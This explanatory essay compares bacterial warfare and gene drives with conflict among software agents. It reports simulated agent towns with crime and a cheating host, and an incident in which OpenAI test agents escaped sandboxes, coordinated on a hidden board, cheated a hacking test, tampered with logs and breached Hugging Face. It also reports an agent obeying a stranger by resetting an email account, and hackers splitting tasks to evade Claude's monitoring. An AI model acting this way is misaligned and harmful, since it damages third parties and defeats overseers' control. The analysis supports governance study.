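A counterattack can protect a cell by killing its attacker, even if it has no effect on other attackers. Deterrence requires an opponent that holds back because it expects retaliation. An animal may learn to do this during its life, but a bacterium that attacks at random does not become more cautious near a retaliator. Its descendants could become less aggressive only if cells that held back survived more often. The 2021 modelling study *The evolution of strategy in bacterial warfare via the regulation of bacteriocins* concludes that retaliation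 between bacteria makes attacks more efficient and does not promote peace.

Retaliation sometimes lowers attackers' survival, and selection could act on that difference. *Agrobacterium tumefaciens Deploys a Superfamily of Type VI Secretion DNase Effectors* (2014) reports that when a plant pathogen was grown alongside *P. aeruginosa*, about five times as many of its cells survived if they lacked a working needle system. Whether disarming is an advantage overall depends on the other neighbours. Suppose an armed cell is 50% more successful than a disarmed one next to ordinary bacteria, but only a fifth as successful next to a retaliator. If a disarmed cell does equally well next to both, disarming is better only when more than about 38% of neighbours are retaliators.

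Selection may also favour attackers that avoid retaliation while still attacking. Smith and colleagues cite research showing that only one of the toxins that *V. cholerae* injects provokes *P. aeruginosa*, so a strain that lost this toxin could keep attacking with the others. Attackers might also evolve resistance to retaliation. In *Trade-offs constrain adaptive pathways to the type VI secretion system survival*, MacGillivray, Ng and colleagues (2023) exposed eight populations of *Escherichia coli* to attack by *V. cholerae* for about 500 generations. The survivors' descendants withstood attacks 27 times better on average. These bacteria were victims, not attackers, but retaliation would do less harm to an attacker with the same resistance.

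*P. aeruginosa* also retaliates by mistake. It seems to detect damage to its outer membrane, so some antibiotics and the harmless tubes that bacteria use to exchange genes can set off its weapon. Even sister cells fire at each other repeatedly. *Initiation of H1-T6SS dueling between Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (George, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) traced these duels to a second needle system, which triggers the one used for retaliation. Cells of the same strain are normally immune to their own toxins, so the duels are probably less dangerous than they look. Software agents that retaliate against copies of themselves might not have this protection.

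### Gene drives that cross borders

These bacteria have no owners, but people can also release organisms for a purpose. A gene drive is a genetic change that passes to more offspring than normal inheritance allows. A parent with one copy can pass it to nearly all its offspring, instead of about half as with an ordinary gene.

Suppose one mosquito in 1,000 carries a harmless gene drive that carriers pass to all their offspring. An offspring lacks the drive only if both parents do, so the share of mosquitoes without it is squared each generation. After ten generations, that share falls from 99.9% to about 36%, and about 64% of mosquitoes carry the drive. An ordinary gene with no effect on survival would still be in about one mosquito in 1,000.

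Researchers want to use gene drives against malaria, which killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024, mostly in Africa. Some drives are meant to stop mosquitoes from spreading the parasite, and others to shrink the mosquito population by making many females sterile. Fredros Okumu argues in Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* that African countries should test the technology themselves instead of rejecting it because of rumours.

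Mosquitoes cross borders, so a country that releases a gene drive may be deciding for its neighbours. If one government wants a mosquito population gone and another wants it left alone, their goals conflict because the insects interbreed. A single release may be enough to start the spread. If ten governments each had an independent 10% chance of making a release, the chance of at least one release would be 65%.

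In October 2026, a United Nations conference in Yerevan adopted decisions on synthetic biology and assessing the risks of modified organisms, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). SciDev.Net's *Malaria control* reported in November that gene-drive research was nearing Africa, which raised questions about who would control its use.

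### Counter-drives in the laboratory

A government that objects to a gene drive might try to stop it by releasing organisms of its own. Scientists have developed genetic changes, called anti-drives or counter-drives, that block a drive's inheritance advantage. A mosquito that inherits both a drive and a counter-drive passes each to only about half its offspring. In the 2021 study *A genetically encoded anti-CRISPR protein constrains gene drive spread*, a single release of counter-drive males kept a caged mosquito population from collapsing but did not eliminate the drive.

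In *Anti-CRISPR Anopheles mosquitoes inhibit gene drive spread under challenging behavioural conditions*, D'Amato, Taxiarchi and colleagues (2024) tested an improved version in more realistic cages, where mosquitoes of different ages lived together. For each of two cage sizes, one cage received only the drive and another received both the drive and the counter-drive.

| Cage | Drive only | Drive and counter-drive |
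|---|---|---|
| Medium | Population collapsed after 274 days | Drive gone by day 180 |
| Large | Population sterile from day 88 | Drive still in 5–20% of mosquitoes during the last 60 days |

The counter-drive prevented a collapse in both sizes of cage, but the researchers kept adding counter-drive males until the end of the experiment, which would be much harder to do across a country. Their computer model had predicted that the drive would disappear from the large cage, and it matched the results well only after they assumed that counter-drive males mated much less successfully there. The experiment used one cage for each condition and no mosquitoes arrived from outside, so it can't show how such a release would work in the wild.

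The drive has a built-in advantage over this countermeasure. The 2022 review *Genetic Approaches for Controlling CRISPR-based Autonomous Homing Gene Drives* explains that the counter-drive follows normal inheritance, so it persists only if it does little harm to its carriers. A small release can start a drive, but an objecting government might have to keep releasing mosquitoes carrying the counter-drive for years.

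Choosing when to release a counter-drive could also be difficult. In D'Amato and colleagues' simulations of large cages, the counter-drive removed the drive more reliably when it was released after 75% of mosquitoes carried the drive than after 15% did. Counter-drive mosquitoes have to mate with drive carriers to have an effect, and early on they rarely meet any. A government that reacts quickly may therefore fail to get rid of the drive, but if it waits, its mosquito population may start to decline.

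A counter-drive could also damage projects that nobody objects to. This one works against any drive that depends on the same DNA-cutting protein, so a country that used it to stop a neighbour's drive might also stop a third country's. Its developers acknowledge that it could affect several programmes at once.

### What carries over to software and robots

The hawk–dove model may describe software agents well even though they have no offspring. If owners gradually replace unsuccessful agents with copies of successful ones, aggressive agents can spread or decline without anyone planning it. But owners can also switch all at once. Suppose 30% of agents are hawks and every owner sees that hawks did better last week. If all the owners switch to hawks, each agent's expected payoff falls to −3, far worse than before. Selection among animals is usually gradual, so the model's balance of 40% hawks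 may be a poor guide to a market where thousands of owners install the same update overnight.

The bacterial results support the view that a robot or software agent that waits to be attacked must survive the first blow, identify its source, and respond strongly enough to stop the attacker. If one hit destroys a drone, programming it to counterattack is useless unless another drone can carry out the counterattack. The results don't support copying the bacteria's double response, because the bacteria's opponents could not escalate in reply, whereas two weapons that each answered one strike with two would double the number of strikes at every step.

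Released organisms differ from other agents mainly in that nobody can recall them. Natural selection will favour whichever insects reproduce best, whether or not they serve their owner's purpose.

Organisms don't bargain either, so their owners have to settle a dispute before the release. Suppose a gene drive is worth 10 to one country and would cost its neighbour 4. Both would be better off if the first country paid the neighbour 6 for its consent, but once the drive is spreading, the first country no longer needs that consent. A counter-drive could give the neighbour some influence even then. If the counter-drive would destroy half the drive's value, the first country should be willing to pay up to 5 to prevent its release, provided it believes the neighbour can afford to keep releasing mosquitoes.

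## Enforcing rules between agents of different owners

The owner of a software agent can restrict it at any time by training its model to refuse certain actions, limiting its tools or running a program that checks each action first. But these safeguards give other owners little assurance. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes one such checking program, safeagents. The agent's owner installs it, can switch it off and keeps its log of blocked actions, so everyone else has to take the owner's word that it is running.

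Even a safeguard that works perfectly won't protect B's test slot if A wants its agent to take it. Safeguards also fail. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite a study in which attackers got past 12 recent defences for language models, most of them more than 90% of the time. And checks on individual agents can miss what a group is doing. Anderson gives the example of an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which hackers using Claude got past Anthropic's monitoring by splitting the campaign into harmless-looking tasks for separate agents.

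Owners could instead agree on rules that apply where one agent's action affects another. On a shared test machine, the system could refuse a request from A's agent to cancel B's job, or it could carry out the request and suspend A's account afterwards. Punishment works only if somebody notices the act, reports it and proves it. Blocking doesn't depend on any of this, but someone has to decide in advance which actions to forbid, and every action has to pass through a system that can refuse it.

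### A town without enforcement

Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) built simulated towns in *Emergence World* to see how AI agents behave over long periods. Each town had ten agents, more than 40 places to visit and over 120 tools for actions such as talking, voting and moving around. Agents lost energy over time and died if they ran out. They could propose laws, which passed with 70% of the vote. The town's rules prohibited theft, violence and arson, but nothing stopped an agent from committing them. Agents could report crimes at the police station, but the reports had no effect.

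The researchers ran five towns for 15 days, with the same roles and starting conditions but different models. *Emergence World*, Emergence AI's own account of the project, gives the crime counts for one representative run of each town.

| Model | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (all dead within about 4 days) |
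| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (all dead within 7 days) |
| A mixture of all four | 352 | 3 |

The Grok and Gemini towns both had about 46 crimes a day, and the Grok town looks less violent only because it ended sooner. Crime doesn't seem to have killed the agents, though. Hyland-Wood and colleagues concluded from the published logs that the agents appeared to have died from lack of energy. This fits the table, where the town with the most crimes lost no agents and a town with only two crimes lost all of them. The choice of model clearly affected how agents treated one another, but these results don't show that violence destroyed any of the towns.

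Agents running Claude committed no crimes in a town by themselves, but in the mixed town they turned to intimidation and theft. Emergence AI suggests that they picked up these habits from the other agents, but doesn't claim to have established the cause. They may also have been responding to attacks or competing for scarce resources. An owner can't assume that an agent that behaves well among copies of itself will also behave well among different agents.

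### Blocking harmful actions

Hyland-Wood and colleagues studied how enforcement would change such a town. The original software isn't public, so they built a smaller version with 39 tools, CoordX World, from the published prompts, rules and logs. Each run lasted two or three simulated days. All ten agents ran a Grok model, which the researchers chose as the hardest case. They ran four studies totaling 79 runs and preregistered each study, recording their hypotheses and methods before the main runs began.

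Enforcement relied on a shared record of signed actions that every party holds and can check without trusting a central operator. A rule attached to the record determines whether an action is valid. Under the strictest rule, the system rejected all four criminal actions: punching, intimidation, theft and arson. In the eight runs with this rule in the first two studies, no agent committed a crime. The system rejected 124 attempts, 109 of them by one agent, Anchor.

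A program that refuses to carry out an action will stop it every time, so the zero is expected. The more informative result is that signing actions made little difference by itself, since a record has an effect only if a rule or a person uses it. Towns where agents signed everything but no rule applied averaged 8.7 crimes per run, compared with 12.3 in towns without signatures. That difference is weak evidence of an effect, because there were only three runs of each kind and they ranged from 0 to 33 crimes.

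Agents also switched to actions that the rules still allowed. In some towns, the system permitted a limited number of each crime. When the agents in one run had used up their allowance for intimidation, they started punching. A blocking rule therefore has to cover every harmful action.

Some harms are hard to define in a rule. An agent can mislead another with an ordinary message, and a rule based on which tool an agent used can't separate lies from honest messages. Other actions are harmful only sometimes. On a shared server, cancelling another user's job may be sabotage or a sensible response to a runaway program, and a simple ban stops both. Hyland-Wood and colleagues didn't measure how much honest agents lose from blocking. They designed the four banned actions to be crimes, so the problem is probably smaller in their town than elsewhere.

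### Punishing the offender

The second and third studies tested punishment. Victims and witnesses could report a crime, and a proven report brought an immediate penalty. In some towns, proof depended on witnesses. The researchers set the probability of proof there to the rate at which police in New South Wales take legal action over similar crimes, from 6.5% for arson to 48.6% for intimidation. In other towns, the system checked the shared record for the signed action.

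At first, agents had to walk to the police station to report a crime, and few did. In the third study, they could report from anywhere. The table covers five runs of each version.

| Version | Crimes per day | Crimes reported | Reports proven |
|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 12.7 | 2% | None |
| Witnesses, police station only | 17.8 | 16% | 40% |
| Shared record, police station only | 17.3 | 4% | 100% |
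| Witnesses, report from anywhere | 15.4 | 32% | 42% |
| Shared record, report from anywhere | 11.8 | 33% | 92% |

When agents could report crimes from anywhere, the shared record raised the proportion of reports that were proven from 42% to 92%, and the few unproven reports didn't match any crime. But this version still had nearly as many crimes per day as the towns with no punishment. The comparison is rough because the runs without punishment lasted three days instead of two.

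One reason is that agents still didn't report two-thirds of the crimes, so offenders were penalized for only 31% of them. According to Hyland-Wood and colleagues, an agent gained 80 points of influence by intimidating someone, which raised its pay, and lost 210 points if a report against it was proven. By the condition for deterrence given earlier, the chance of punishment would have to exceed 80/210, or 38%. A purely self-interested agent would therefore have kept intimidating others, so the experiment doesn't show that a sufficiently likely penalty would fail.

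Anchor might have ignored penalties even if they had been guaranteed. Its profile, which the researchers took from Emergence World, included an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", including through "physical confrontations". In the third study, Anchor committed 233 of the 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 penalties. Sanctioned agents typically committed another crime on their next turn, within an hour of simulated time. In its written reasoning, Anchor treated a report as further conflict, so it may have seen a penalty as progress towards its goal.

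The other nine agents committed 28 crimes when proof depended on witnesses and 11 when it came from the record. The greater certainty of proof may have deterred them, but the researchers also told agents in the version with the record that a reported crime would always be proven, so the announcement alone could have made the difference. Results varied a lot between runs. The version with the record had fewer crimes in four of five matched pairs, and a result at least that good would occur 19% of the time by chance.

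Other experiments that Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite suggest that language models can respond to punishment. In one, agents committed fewer simulated crimes when they expected harsher penalties. In another, with a marketplace of 18 agents, a mediator that guaranteed both sides of each trade worked better than costly sanctions or a court. Punishment may therefore influence many agents but not the one whose instructions reward conflict.

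Reporting also carried a risk in the third study, where offenders committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them. Some of these were probably coincidence, since Anchor constantly attacked other agents, but a system that relies on victims to report crimes exposes them to retaliation, as eBay's did to buyers before 2008. Blocking avoids this risk because it doesn't depend on reports.

### When the host cheats

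One honest program ran the town in the first three studies, and Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary central log could have done the same job as their shared record. For the fourth study, they divided the agents among three organisations. Organisation C had four agents, including Anchor, and A and B had three each. In half of the 20 runs, C hosted the platform, so it checked every action, kept the only log and judged every report.

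When C was honest, no agent committed a crime. The researchers then programmed C to let its own agents break the rules, delete their crimes from the log and file false reports against the other organisations' agents. Anchor committed 71 crimes, 39 of them against C's own agents. The host rejected all 42 genuine complaints and upheld all 55 false ones, so innocent agents received 55 penalties.

With the shared record, an action took effect only if both of the other organisations accepted it, and no organisation judged reports against its own agents. C tried the same cheats, but they led to no crimes and no false convictions. The researchers say this result follows from the design. It doesn't cover another way to cheat, in which an organisation obstructs the others by rejecting their valid actions. The others could use the record to show that the rejection was wrong, but the action still wouldn't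 take effect.

The researchers expected the agents of A and B to respond to the dishonest host by striking back, or by no longer reporting crimes once their complaints had no effect. Instead, the agents filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, and they attempted about as many attacks on C's agents as under the honest host. Nobody proposed removing any of C's agents. Two days may be too short for these responses to appear, but an owner shouldn't count on its agent to notice that a platform is cheating.

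All four studies used one model and had one main offender, whose profile called for conflict. Two of the three researchers designed the CoordX protocol behind the record, and all three designed its system of rules. They published their code and data and reported every run, which makes their results easier to check. The agents had no way to attack the record, but a capable agent that couldn't get an action approved might look for a way around the system, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

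### Holding the owner responsible

If penalties have no effect on Anchor, they could fall on whoever wrote its instructions. An owner has money to lose and can rewrite an agent's profile, take away its tools or shut it down. Suppose a safeguard would cost an owner 20 and reduce the chance of an attack that does 400 of harm from 10% to 2%. It prevents 32 of expected harm, so it is worth having. An owner that is certain to pay for any harm will install it. If victims can identify the owner only half the time, the safeguard saves the owner just 16, so the owner does better without it.

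OpenAI said that one of its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, while the company was testing its models' hacking skills. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had intentionally reduced the models' safeguards for the test. OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring, according to Anderson. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the protections the company uses in its products, which it had chosen not to run, would have detected the attack.

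OpenAI had placed the agents in separate sandboxes, which are supposed to isolate programs from one another and from the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents nevertheless coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) puts the number of agents on the board at about 1,200. Within four hours, the agents had developed a universal way to cheat on the hacking test. They then worked for days to get the scoring program to accept it, and tried to tamper with logs.

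About 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They gained access to five customer datasets. Hugging Face believes the agents were looking for answers to the test.

Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and concluded that an autonomous AI system was responsible for the attack, but it couldn't tell which model. OpenAI later said that the agents were its own. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI had not known about the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face could learn from its logs how the attack worked, but the public learned from OpenAI whose agents had carried it out. An owner that was less forthcoming, or that never checked, might have stayed anonymous.

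### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It argues that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. Because this argument faults the company's decisions, the state doesn't have to establish what the agents intended.

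California relies on its Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on the law of public nuisance, which protects rights that a community shares. California also argues in its complaint that people who use the internet should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. This is the economic case for liability, since an owner that can leave others to bear the harm has too little reason to prevent it.

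OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). That may be true, but it is a weak defence if the other labs could also have prevented such attacks. The court has not yet ruled on any of the state's claims.

The fines may be too small to matter much. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business. If the court counted each of the 700 attacking agents as a violation, the total would be $3.5 million. If it counted incidents, the 80 or so cases in which OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents during tests would bring the total to about $400,000. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change its practices under court order, and either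 could affect the company far more than the fines.

Liability can also discourage owners from admitting what their agents did. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. An owner that expects every admission to lead to a lawsuit has reason to say less and perhaps to look less closely. Lawmakers could counter this by making concealment more expensive than disclosure, but they would still need a way to discover hidden incidents.

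### Agents that obey strangers

OpenAI both made the models and ran the agents, so California didn't have to divide the blame between a developer and an owner. Deciding who should pay is often harder, especially when an agent acts on a stranger's instructions. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues studied this risk in *Agents of Chaos* in February 2026. They gave six agents email accounts, long-term memory and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to break the agents' defences and found at least ten significant security breaches.

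One agent, Ash, belonged to a researcher called Chris. Another researcher, Natalie, emailed Ash a fictional password and asked it to keep this secret. After Ash revealed that a secret existed, Natalie asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool to delete messages, so it suggested resetting its whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" option. It asked Natalie to confirm, although she had no authority over the account, and then went ahead. Ash lost access to its mail and did not properly check that the secret was gone.

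Natalie gave the order, Chris had given Ash the power to carry it out, and the developer of Kimi K2.5 had trained the model Ash ran on. A court could hold the owner liable first, because the owner controls the agent's permissions, and then let the owner recover the money from whoever misused the agent or sold a defective model. This would encourage owners to limit what their agents can do for strangers, but it might also make individuals reluctant to use agents whose weaknesses they can't judge.

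In a shared record, Ash's signature would prove that Ash had reset the account, but not that Natalie had told it to, unless the record also included her messages. The same problem arises when one agent persuades another to do something harmful. Shapira and colleagues didn't try to measure how often agents obey strangers. They also ignored the software's security advice against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent, so a more careful owner might have avoided some of the failures.

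### Identifiers and registries

Victims can hold an agent's owner liable only if they can trace the agent to that owner. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a 2026 memo that grew out of a workshop with the Brookings Institution, recommends standard identifiers for agents and registries of models. It also calls for tests of how agents interact, continuous monitoring with automatic containment, and incident reporting systems. It proposes liability, insurance and purchasing standards as incentives for owners.

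A marketplace could refuse to deal with agents that have no identifier. But identifiers work best for agents that request access openly, because an intruder has no reason to present one. OpenAI's agents, for example, got into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset that exploited weaknesses in its software.

A registry of models might have narrowed the search, but thousands of owners can run the same model, so identifying the model wouldn't be enough to find the owner. A public registry might also have omitted one of the models in the attack, which was unreleased.

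The other recommendations have limits too. Testing agents in groups would probably reveal problems that tests of single agents miss, but the break-in began during a test, so testers need reliable containment. Automatic containment is essential when agents escalate within seconds, and trading halts are a precedent for it. But the Hugging Face attack lasted two and a half days, so a person who was watching could have stopped it.

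Identifiers also threaten privacy. If your agent uses the same one to book a medical appointment, search for a job and buy a plane ticket, the businesses involved could combine their records and learn a great deal about you. Shared records add to the risk. In the CoordX protocol, every party keeps a copy of every entry, including any private information in it, and a party that the others later exclude keeps its copies. The computers that relay entries can't read them but can detect who is communicating with whom, and when.

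A registry could reduce the privacy problem by working like car number plates. Each agent could use a different identifier for each service, and only the registry would know which owner was behind them. It would reveal the owner's name after a serious incident, perhaps on a court's order. But the registry's operator would have much the same power as the host in the CoordX study. It could protect its own agents by claiming that it had no record of them, or expose the owners of rival agents. Requiring two independent bodies to approve each disclosure would make improper exposure harder, but either body could still conceal an owner by refusing approval.

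Compulsory registration could also stop some people from using agents. If registration cost each owner $500, a company with 10,000 agents would pay five cents per agent, while a student with one agent would pay the full $500. People who need anonymity, such as a journalist's sources, might give up agents too. One compromise would be to require an identifier only for actions that can seriously harm others. An agent could then read public pages anonymously but would need an identifier to change another owner's data or cancel that owner's jobs.
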